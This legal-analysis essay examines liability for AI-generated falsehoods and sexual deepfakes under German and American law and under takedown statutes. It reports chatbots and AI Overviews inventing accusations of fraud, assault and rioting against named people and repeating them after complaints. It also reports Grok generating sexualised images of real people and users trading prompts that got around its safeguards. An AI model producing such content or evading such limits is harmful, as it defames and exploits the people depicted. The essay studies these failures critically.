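The court held Google directly liable on three grounds, which PPC Land sets out. The first was the form of the summaries, which were newly worded answers with their own headings and advice rather than lists of pages. Google had introduced the AI and alone had influence over its algorithms, so it was responsible for the results.

The court gave more weight to the second ground, that the summaries contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the other companies or reported that they often changed their names.

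The third ground was that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The publishers could not take action against the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusations. If Google had to respond only to obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some checking to recognise.

These grounds are strongest when the AI invents something. If Google had accurately summarised a false newspaper article, the publishers could have sued the newspaper, and only the first ground would clearly apply. The court partly covered such cases. Some real customers had complained online about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, but Google had turned these complaints into its own statements and could not prove them true.

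Google also argued that sensible users know they should check AI answers and can do so through the links. The court replied that people are not normally excused for a statement just because others could disprove it through further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that the summaries contained no hint that they might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Google might add a warning, which helped the chatbot company in Hangzhou, but the Munich court's main argument would still apply.

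The publishers lost on two points. The court refused to ban the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because they had not shown it to be false and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions dishonestly and collected debts, because it found that claim in neither summary. This is surprising, since the first summary, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with almost those words. But the summary uses them to describe a "known scheme", and the court may have thought that readers would have to connect the scheme to the publishers on their own.

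### Why changing the summary was not enough

Google argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition because a revision through machine learning had removed the disputed texts. The court accepted that the texts were not appearing at the time. It still saw a risk, because Google had not signed a declaration and, even by its own account, could not rule out that its algorithms would show the claims again.

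A newspaper that deletes an article knows the article will not reappear on its own, but Google's AI generates a new summary for each search and could repeat a defamatory claim. Google therefore has to either promise to pay if the claim reappears or accept a court order.

The safest way to comply may be to stop showing AI summaries for searches about the publishers. Users would lose little, since they would still get the ordinary search results. A chatbot has no ordinary results to show instead, so the equivalent would be refusing to discuss the person at all.

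The order describes the banned claims in general terms but ties them to the two summaries in the case, so it is also unclear which rewordings it covers. An accusation with the same meaning in slightly different words would probably still breach it, but a looser hint at fraud might not.

The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check the summaries began only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google had still not checked. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting their authors. An employee who opened the cited article would have seen that it was about someone else. Such a comparison is possible for a summary based on a web search, but a chatbot that answers from its training has no sources to compare.

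A higher court could therefore add a notice requirement without changing the result for these publishers. Google has said it will appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, and describes the case as one of "specific and narrow errors". No decision on an appeal was known by early December 2026.

### Hamburg, Frankfurt, Hamm and Berlin

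A Hamburg court had already reached a similar result for a chatbot. On August 6, 2025, Grok replied publicly to a user on X with a list of organisations that depended on government money. The list included Campact, a German campaign group, which denies receiving any. On September 23, with the post still online, the court forbade xAI, the company behind Grok, to repeat the claim, with the same maximum fine of 250,000 euros per breach.

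In LG Hamburg (2025), the judges held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on Grok's account. They thought users would take Grok's posts as fact, partly because the chatbot described its statements as fact-based. xAI had not tried to show that the statement was true. The reasoning is a few paragraphs long and does not discuss whether xAI needed notice, so it offers limited guidance for a company that contests such a case. The published copy does not make clear whether the order is final.

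In Frankfurt, a surgeon sued Google under competition law over an AI Overview. On September 10, 2025, the court accepted that a false summary could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because this one was not false, PPC Land reports.

A court can still act against a company that corrects an error quickly, as a case in Hamm shows. A chatbot on a cosmetic medicine practice's website described the practice's two directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not. When a consumer association complained in April 2025, the practice immediately switched the chatbot off. It then had the chatbot's instructions changed and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. But it refused to sign a declaration, and on May 12, 2026 the court ordered it to desist.

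The judges treated the ease of the repair as evidence that the practice controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the error before launch. Leaving the error in place would hardly have helped the practice's defence, though this reasoning may seem to punish it for acting responsibly. The practice had also advertised other doctors who really were specialists, and the filter, by blocking that word, probably made it harder for the chatbot to tell patients so.

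The Hamm ruling was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could then consider when a company is liable for its chatbot's statements. But the case rests on unfair competition law, where German courts no longer use the doctrine of indirect liability, so the result might not settle that question for defamation cases.

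A Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company wanted to stop Google from naming its brands in AI answers about cheap imitations. The court found in LG Berlin II (2026) that Google did not steer the content of the answers and merely provided the technical means to present what other websites published. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that only Google had influence over the AI.

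The two courts applied different tests, though. The Berlin judges had to decide whether Google had used the trade marks in its own commercial communication. The websites behind the answers in that case did compare the perfumes, whereas no source linked the Munich publishers to the other companies. The perfume company also made clear that it was not suing Google for failing to act after notice. The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin ruling on appeal, but the ruling is weak support for a company that invents an accusation and leaves it up after a complaint.

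### A duty that depends on knowledge

In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs Drawing Experience on Internet Intermediary*, Feng argues against direct liability because the AI system, not the company, produces the harmful text, and the company often cannot foresee a particular output. In Feng's view, the company should be liable only if it breached a duty of care, and that duty should normally depend on its knowing about the specific falsehood.

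The company would usually learn of the problem from a complaint. It would then have to keep the output from reaching users again, as far as this was technically feasible and economically reasonable. It would have to look for problems without a complaint only if its service carried a particularly high risk, as with the platform for user-trained add-on models in the second Ultraman case. Feng criticises an earlier ruling from Kiel that held the operator of an automated company-information website directly liable whether or not it knew of the error. Feng warns that such a rule could require companies to monitor every output.

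On the Munich facts, Google would have done nothing wrong in January. Its duty could have begun on February 2, although Feng limits the duty to clearly apparent illegality. Google argued in court that the complaints did not meet that standard. That argument is unconvincing for the alleged link to the other companies, because the cited article did not mention the publishers. The summary of February 10 would then probably have breached the duty, unless eight days was too short to act. The claims about undelivered subscriptions are less clear, since customers had posted similar complaints. The publishers would probably have won the central part of their case but might have lost more of the rest.

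The two approaches would differ more if Google had fixed the summaries on February 3. Under Feng's rule, Google would have committed no breach and faced no order, so it would have had a strong reason to act fast. But the publishers would have had to watch for the claims and complain again if the claims returned. Under the Munich court's approach, the publishers could still have obtained an order, though that would change if a higher court added a notice requirement.

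Feng's concern about constant monitoring would be more persuasive if courts also awarded damages against companies that were not at fault. A careful company that is ordered to desist must pay legal fees and risks later fines, but it owes no compensation for the first error. A rule that bases liability on knowledge must also cover errors that a company should have expected. The Hamm judges held that the medical practice would have been liable even under a duty of care, because patients were bound to ask about its doctors' qualifications.

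Feng would exempt developers that supply models to businesses or release open-weight models, even after a victim notifies them, because the businesses control how they use the models. The exemption would not cover Google's AI Overviews, because Google offers them to the public itself. But a small practice that rented a model for its chatbot would have to correct the chatbot's errors alone, like the website in the first Ultraman case.

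## Fault, notice and retraction in American defamation law

The Munich court could forbid Google to repeat a false claim without finding that Google had been careless. American defamation law mainly provides compensation, and a company owes none unless it was at fault. No general rule requires a company to correct a falsehood, and American courts have traditionally been reluctant to forbid anyone to repeat one. But a company that ignores a complaint will struggle to claim later that it did not know about the falsehood.

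### What the victim has to prove

Defamation law varies by state. In Delaware, according to Adams (2026) in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a claim has five elements: the statement is defamatory, the defendant published it to a third party, it refers to the plaintiff, the third party would understand it as defamatory, and it caused injury. The statement must also be false. A statement is "published" if someone other than the victim received it, so a private chat can be enough.

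The plaintiff then has to prove fault. A private person generally needs to show negligence, such as failing to check whether the statement was true. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", a standard the Supreme Court set in 1964 in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. It means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require ill will. They must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. The official in the fake embezzlement story would have to prove actual malice.

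Actual malice depends on what the publisher knew when it published. A complaint about a newspaper article usually arrives after publication, so it is weak evidence of what the editors knew beforehand. But if a public official complains to OpenAI on Monday about an accusation ChatGPT made against him, and ChatGPT repeats it to another user on Friday, OpenAI had his complaint before the second publication. Notice may therefore be stronger evidence of actual malice against a chatbot company than against a newspaper.

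Many states also have retraction statutes, which reduce the damages a plaintiff can recover if the publisher never had a chance to correct the statement. In Georgia, a plaintiff who did not ask for a correction cannot recover punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish serious misconduct. California limits damages further when the defendant is a news publication or broadcaster. The plaintiff can recover only specific financial losses unless the defendant fails to publish a correction after a timely demand.

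These statutes give a company a reason to correct a statement but do not oblige it to. They also suit newspapers better than chatbots, because a newspaper can print a correction in its next issue, where many of the same readers will see it, and a chatbot has no regular edition in which to do the same.

### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT's summary described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding and embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of fraud or embezzlement. He sued OpenAI in June 2023. The court refused to dismiss the case, but on May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, it ruled for OpenAI without a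 trial.

The first of the court's three grounds was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the answer, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes.

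The second ground was fault. Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent facts. But knowing in general that a chatbot makes mistakes was not enough, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He had suffered no financial loss, and Georgia's retraction statute ruled out punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. Requesting a correction would have taken little effort, and it would have helped him prove fault if ChatGPT had kept producing the same accusation in answers to other people.

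The warnings are the least secure ground for the ruling. Riehl, a journalist, could compare the summary with the original complaint, and he did not believe the summary. Someone who glances at an AI summary above their search results may well believe it. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) describes the ruling as reassuring for developers, but on narrow grounds.

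Google nevertheless made the same argument about its search summaries in January 2026, when it told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (2026). The Munich court rejected a similar argument. If American courts accepted Google's argument for every product with a disclaimer, companies would have little reason to act on complaints, because even a falsehood they knew about would not count as defamation.

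### Starbuck's complaints to Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two AI companies. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled in August and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement produced no ruling, but it may have given Starbuck more influence over Meta's model than a court would have. A victim without his public profile could hardly expect the same offer.

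Starbuck's case against Google began with complaints about Bard, the company's chatbot at the time. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard was spreading falsehoods about him, and tagged Google and its chief executive. Bard had linked him to a white supremacist and, when asked, had produced arguments for executing him. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard with its newer Gemini product that month. Starbuck later sent two letters, which Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

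The lawsuit, filed in October 2025, concerns 22 answers that Google's AI products gave after those letters, between August 14 and October 17. They included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had shot a man in the leg, and that he had abused an ex-wife, who does not exist. Four repeated the claim about the Capitol riot. Google does not contend that any of the 22 answers is true.

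On July 24, 2026, the Delaware court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes the state's rules on this point as unusually permissive.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements. He replied that two people had approached him about claims they had seen, and he cited output from Google's own AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. The objection is strong, because a chatbot that invents facts about a person can also invent a user count. The judge left the question for later, since rejecting the number at that stage would have meant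 drawing a conclusion in Google's favour.

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but, before any evidence had been presented, would not rule out that the system could examine its own design and had reported it accurately.

The letters matter more for a duty to correct. Neither side had given them to the court, so the judge did not know which statements they identified. She reasoned that they might have listed the same 22 accusations and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who might then have failed to act when they could have. Courts can treat a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice, but Starbuck will have to prove each of the facts the judge supposed. The ruling therefore does not establish that a letter to a company's legal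 department makes the company liable for any later false statements by its chatbot.

Google also argued that Starbuck had not shown any damage. The judge accepted emotional distress as enough, since Starbuck had described fearing an attack on his family. She distinguished the Walters case because the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence about the warnings and how Riehl had read the answer.

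For the purposes of its motion, Google assumed that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not rule on that. She also left open what effect Google's disclaimers have, which employees' knowledge counts, and whether Google could have fixed the problem. No later ruling in the case was known by early December 2026.

### A private company with lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has an easier case than Starbuck. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, some customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, alleging that AI Overviews had invented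 the state lawsuit and cited pages that did not mention it.

According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the company's case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to real losses. If the court agrees that the company is a private figure, the company can seek compensation for negligence without proving that anyone at Google knew of the falsehood. It could argue, for instance, that Google should have checked the summary against the cited pages. Notice would then matter less than it does for Starbuck.

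A victim's own correction can achieve little. In one alleged loss, a customer with a $150,000 contract asked about the lawsuit in March 2025 and cancelled even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claim was false.

Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court. No ruling on whether Google defamed the company was known by early December 2026. As of late 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

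### Volokh's proposal for known falsehoods

Volokh thinks existing law already comes close to a duty to correct. In *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh (2026) argues that a court could find that an AI company acted knowingly or recklessly if it was told that its software regularly makes a specific false statement about a person or business and did not take "prompt and reasonable steps" to stop this. The company would then be liable even to a public figure. He would also let private victims recover proven losses caused by negligent design, whether or not they had complained.

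For public figures, this resembles Feng's rule, which ties liability to knowledge of the specific falsehood. The company would have to decide whether the complaint was true, how many versions of the statement to block, and who on its staff should receive the complaint.

Two recent lawsuits show how hard it can be to verify a complaint. Sergii Grybniak sold crypto tokens, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of fraud and of failing to register the offering. A court found against him on registration but left the fraud claims for trial, and he settled without admitting anything. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), Google's AI and Grok both generated statements that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud or misrepresentation. He alleges that this continued after he told Google and X about the error.

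To check Grybniak's complaint, an employee would have had to read the court's decisions, because the SEC really had accused him of fraud but no judge had agreed. Wolf River's complaint would have been easier to check, because it concerned a lawsuit that did not exist. A bare denial should not be enough to prove that a company knew a statement was false, since guilty people also deny accusations. A victim therefore needs to send evidence, and a company that received good evidence and never looked at it could reasonably be called reckless.

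Blocking the statement is usually cheaper than checking whether it is true, and defamation law does not penalise developers for removing too much. But a filter that blocked any text with Grybniak's name near the word "fraud" would also hide the SEC's accusation from people thinking of investing with him.

Notice is also harder to apply when later outputs differ from the one reported, as they did in Starbuck's case. His first complaints were about a supposed link to a white supremacist, while the later answers accused him of assault, stalking and a shooting. If notice covers only the statement in the complaint, he would have to complain again after each new accusation. If it covers every false accusation about him, Google might have to stop its AI from discussing him. Volokh's requirement of reasonable steps allows something in between. A company that blocked the reported accusation and its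 obvious variants would probably not be reckless just because one unusual wording got through. If its model kept inventing accusations about the same person, the company might still have to look for the cause.

American courts also require the plaintiff to prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, not in the software. In Starbuck's case, the employee who answered his emails knew about the problem but may have had no control over Bard. The lawyers who received his letters may not have controlled Gemini either. Read strictly, this rule would give a company a reason to keep complaints away from its engineers. Adams was not willing to assume, without evidence, that the legal department fell outside the group responsible.

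A statute could require AI companies to name an address for reports of false statements, like the copyright rule on registered agents, and treat any report received there as known to the people who can fix the model.

Volokh himself takes the total cost of such claims seriously. He notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that allowing any claims over AI output will lead to many more, "sound or not". Legal fees could burden a small developer more than damages would. The nine American lawsuits he had counted by June 2026 do not yet suggest a surge, though a large award to Wolf River could encourage others to sue.

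### Whether Section 230 protects generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 could make all of this irrelevant. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the safe harbours in copyright law and the EU's Digital Services Act, it does not require the service to act on complaints. If someone posts the fake embezzlement story on a social network, the official generally cannot sue the network for defamation, even if it ignores his evidence.

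A service loses Section 230 immunity if it helped create the information. AI companies might argue that a chatbot only "remixes" other people's writing. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail if the false claim did not exist before the chatbot made it. It also cites Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words people have encountered. Volokh adds that a company whose program assembles a defamatory text word by word has materially contributed to what makes the text unlawful. John Goldberg, a Harvard law professor, largely agrees. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, he considers AI companies substantially more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms.

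Companies have a better argument when the user supplies the accusation. If someone writes that the official stole road money and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the chatbot adds nothing defamatory. A request for a complete news story is harder to classify, because the user provides the central lie and the model may add a fake audit and quotations.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, a case in a federal court in California, victims of an investment scam alleged that fraudsters had used Meta's AI tool to write and illustrate their Facebook advertisements. In March 2026, the judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the text without the fraudsters' ideas, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta", so Section 230 did not protect it. The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar lawsuit alleging that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, because Section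 230 still protected spreading other people's content.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reads *Bouck* as suggesting that Section 230 covers little of what generative AI produces, except where a model repeats existing material word for word. The ruling came before any evidence and does not bind other courts. The victims ultimately lost in June, when the judge held that if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, federal securities law barred the victims' state-law claims. A defamation plaintiff would not face that obstacle.

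The *Bouck* judge also took a stricter view of what a company knows. Meta argued that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements, but he answered that a company cannot claim ignorance just because a program did the first check. Applied to defamation, this reasoning could make it harder for an AI company to claim ignorance by automating its handling of complaints. But *Bouck* was about fraud, so the special protection for speech about public figures did not arise, and Eric Goldman's blog criticises the judge for dealing too superficially with the question of when a machine "knows" something.

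Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's lawsuit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. According to Deeplinks' *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), a company can therefore no longer appeal immediately when a trial court rejects its Section 230 defence. An AI company with a good defence, for example because the user wrote the accusation, may have to litigate the whole case in the trial court before a higher court considers that defence.

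## Takedown deadlines for sexual deepfakes

American defamation law gives companies reasons to correct a falsehood but seldom orders them to. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), by contrast, requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, if it was published without that person's consent. The Act covers real photographs as well as deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. It became law on May 19, 2025, and gave platforms a year to prepare.

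Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of deliberate misuse, and in one respect they are easier to judge than the fake embezzlement story. A platform that receives the official's complaint has to work out whether he stole the money. A woman who reports a sexual deepfake of herself has to show only that she did not agree to its publication, not that anything is false. But the platform cannot tell from a picture whether she consented, so it largely has to take her word for it.

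### What the Act requires

Suppose a man copies a colleague's holiday photo from X, has an AI tool turn it into a nude picture, and posts the result. The Act makes posting it a federal crime, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if she is a minor. For an AI image, prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. If the victim is an adult, they also have to show that the publication harmed her or that he meant it to, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. Threatening to post such a picture can also be a crime under the Act, but making one and keeping it is not.

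To have the picture removed, the colleague sends the platform a signed written request with her contact details and enough information to find the picture. She adds a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent. Someone she authorises can send the request for her. She doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake or say who made it.

The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". This duty is narrower than the order in the first Ultraman case in China, which covered substantially similar images. If the man makes a second picture from the same photo, it is not an identical copy, so the colleague has to send another request. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that generative AI can rapidly produce many distinct images, so victims may struggle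 to keep up.

In other ways, the duty to remove is broader than the crime. The section on removal does not repeat the requirement that a fake look real or the exception for matters of public concern, so a platform may have to delete a picture even if posting it was not a crime. Both parts of the Act apply only to intimate images, though, and according to Techdirt, the definition does not cover pictures of people in bikinis or lingerie.

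The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules. A platform that breaks them faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, but the Act does not let victims sue the platform. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, a law firm's guide, argues that a single complaint is enough to establish a violation if it shows a valid request and a picture that is still online. This may be slightly overstated, since the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", and a platform that missed one request out of thousands might have a defence.

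### Whether an image generator is covered

The Act applies to websites, apps and online services that are open to the public and meet one of two tests. Either the service primarily provides a forum for users' content, or it publishes, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. X meets the first test. A general-purpose chatbot that makes such an image in a private conversation seems to meet neither, because a private conversation is not a forum and such images are not the chatbot's regular business.

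"Nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude image, come closer to meeting the second test. The day after enforcement began, the FTC (2026) announced that it had sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer them. In the template letter, the FTC (2026) told each company that staff had reason to believe the Act covered it, and asked it to get in touch within 48 hours. The FTC quoted both tests without specifying which one the company met, and said the letter was not a formal determination.

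Even if the FTC's staff are right, this part of the Act requires little of a nudify company. The violation described in the letters is the lack of a process for removal requests. A company could fix that by adding a form and deleting published pictures when victims complain, and still keep making new ones.

| Where the picture is | What the Act requires after a valid request |
|---|---|
| In a public post on X | X must remove it, and known identical copies, within 48 hours |
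| In a nudify site's public gallery | The same, if the FTC's staff are right that the Act covers these sites |
| In a private chat with an image generator | Probably nothing, because nobody has published the picture there |
| On another social network, where the user posted it after downloading it | That network must remove it; the generator's company has no duty |
| In a new version made from the same photo | Nothing until the victim finds it and sends another request |

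In none of these situations does the Act require anyone to change the model.

### When one group owns the generator and the platform

X and Grok belonged to the same group, which could therefore both delete a picture and change the generator that made it.

Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's lawsuit, as reported in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that because X had put the editor inside the social network, a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, sexualise it and circulate the result on the same service. By January 2026 this had caused an international backlash. The lawsuit describes X as "flooded" with sexualised content, mostly of women, and researchers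 warned that some images appeared to show children.

The Take It Down Act would have helped only some of these victims. Its removal rules were not yet in force, and many of the images showed people in bikinis.

Elon Musk, who controls both companies, at first joined in. He had Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect" (Masnick, 2026, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*). After reports that users were doing this to children, he warned that people who made illegal content would "suffer consequences".

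Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and other governments opened investigations, including the European Commission's inquiry into X. Grok then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia argues that the abuse continued and that this change "simply made that generation profitable". In January X also announced changes meant to keep Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothes. Virginia calls X's statements about these changes misleading, partly because people could still make sexualised images in Grok's separate app and on its website.

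In January, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI, Grok's developer, that its limited measures appeared to have reduced the volume of sexual deepfakes. They wanted assurances that the safeguards would last, and urged xAI to honour removal requests before the Act required it.

The letter asked for much more than takedown. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office, says xAI was to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing such images, eliminate those it had already produced, act against the users responsible, and let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. Common ownership of X and Grok makes this last step more practical, because when a photo comes from a post on X, the group knows whose post it is and can check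 that person's settings before Grok edits it. A separate image generator usually can't do this. The setting would not help if someone uploaded the photo from elsewhere.

### Lawsuits over Grok

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which by then owned X and xAI, along with X and two companies that used to carry the xAI name. Both states argue under consumer protection law that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and neither relies mainly on a duty to remove images. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Virginia Attorney General's Office says it is suing on behalf of the millions of Virginians with X accounts, whom it says the company falsely assured that their images would be safe.

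Virginia also alleges that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Users openly traded prompts that got around Grok's limits, and Virginia says the companies failed to deal with these prompts quickly. This last allegation comes closest to a duty to correct the system, because it concerns what the companies did once a particular weakness was public.

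Suing companies over broken promises is a limited way to make them correct their models, because a company that promised less would be harder to sue. Oregon partly avoids this by also arguing that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice, whatever the companies had said about it. If that argument succeeds, it would apply to the design of an image generator even when the developer's corporate group doesn't include a platform.

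Virginia asks for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, while Oregon law allows up to $25,000. Both states also want court orders against further violations and the return of any gains. The orders could matter more than the money because, as Popular AI notes, their wording would determine what the companies have to change and how much freedom their engineers have to choose a fix.

X's safety team replied that X and Grok prohibit explicit images of real people made without their consent. It said users had deliberately got around the safeguards and that the company had since tightened them. Virginia says its investigators still got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued.

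The company has also tried to place responsibility on users in court. In July 2026, xAI sued a man in South Carolina, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that this was the company's first lawsuit against a user. Police have arrested several people for using Grok in this way, in some cases after X reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. But as Hilbert recognises in the layered scheme, a user's guilt does not show that the provider's safeguards were adequate.

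Victims have also sued xAI. One proposed class action alleges that the company used Grok's abusive images to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If this is true, deleting the images from X would not be enough, because the model would already have been trained on them. As of early December 2026, the two state cases were unresolved, and there was no known ruling in the private cases on whether xAI is liable.

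### Duties on the tool itself

Minnesota has passed a law against nudification technology itself. Unlike a takedown rule, the law is meant to prevent the images from being made. xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns both nudify apps and Grok's conduct but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks xAI is probably right that it is unconstitutional.

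Deciding which tools a ban of this kind should cover is difficult. A site that advertises undressing strangers is easy to identify. A general image editor can produce the same picture, but people also use it to design swimwear or retouch photos of themselves. Covering every tool that can make such an image could force developers to block many lawful edits, but a law limited to tools sold for that purpose might miss Grok. As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling in the Minnesota case.

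India combines a duty covering the tool with much shorter takedown deadlines. Its amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. Platforms now have two hours to remove nonconsensual intimate images after a complaint, down from 24, according to TelecomLive's *Just two hours* (2026). The limit for government and court orders fell from 36 hours to three.

The Indian rules also require intermediaries that offer AI generation tools to take technical measures to prevent users from making or sharing unlawful content, including nonconsensual intimate images. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that companies must warn users that violators can lose their accounts and have their identities disclosed to the victim. Disclosure could help the colleague more than deletion alone, because she could then take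 action against the man before he makes another picture. The Indian duty to prevent unlawful content also covers the private chat, which the American Act probably does not cover.

### Speed and false requests

Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* (2026) gives the case for short deadlines, which is that deepfakes spread across platforms in minutes while complaint systems work slowly. Once other people have saved a picture, deleting the original achieves much less. But Policy Circle also warns that India's limits could lead to opaque censorship and make it harder for small platforms to enter the market. A small company may have nobody on duty overnight who can assess a complaint, and automatic deletion would then be the cheapest way to meet a two-hour limit.

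The American limit of 48 hours gives platforms more time, but the Act has few safeguards against false requests. Techdirt objects that the Act sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith and does not require platforms to offer an appeal to the person who posted the image. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability if the circumstances made the image look unlawful, while one that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty. The safest policy for a platform is therefore often to delete the image without looking closely.

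Techdirt considers queer and transgender people and sex workers particularly vulnerable to false reports, since someone who dislikes their lawful pictures could report the pictures as nonconsensual. It also notes that President Trump vowed to use the Act against unflattering speech about himself, and that his appointees run the agency that enforces it. Requests must come from the person in the image or someone acting for them, which offers some protection, but only if platforms check who sent the request.

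Such checks can also hurt victims. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act is US Law* argues that making victims hand over sensitive personal information hurts them further and slows removal, and that nobody should have to create an account to report an image. Requiring an identity card from everyone would catch more false requests, but it would also deter some victims from reporting.

Allowing appeals after removal would avoid much of this conflict, because the platform could still delete the image within 48 hours and restore it later if the request proved false. A lawful picture would be offline for a few days, which is usually a smaller harm than leaving a sexual deepfake online for the same time. The Digital Services Act already requires EU platforms to offer appeals. Penalties for knowingly false requests would not delay removal either, though they would have to spare victims who make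 honest mistakes.

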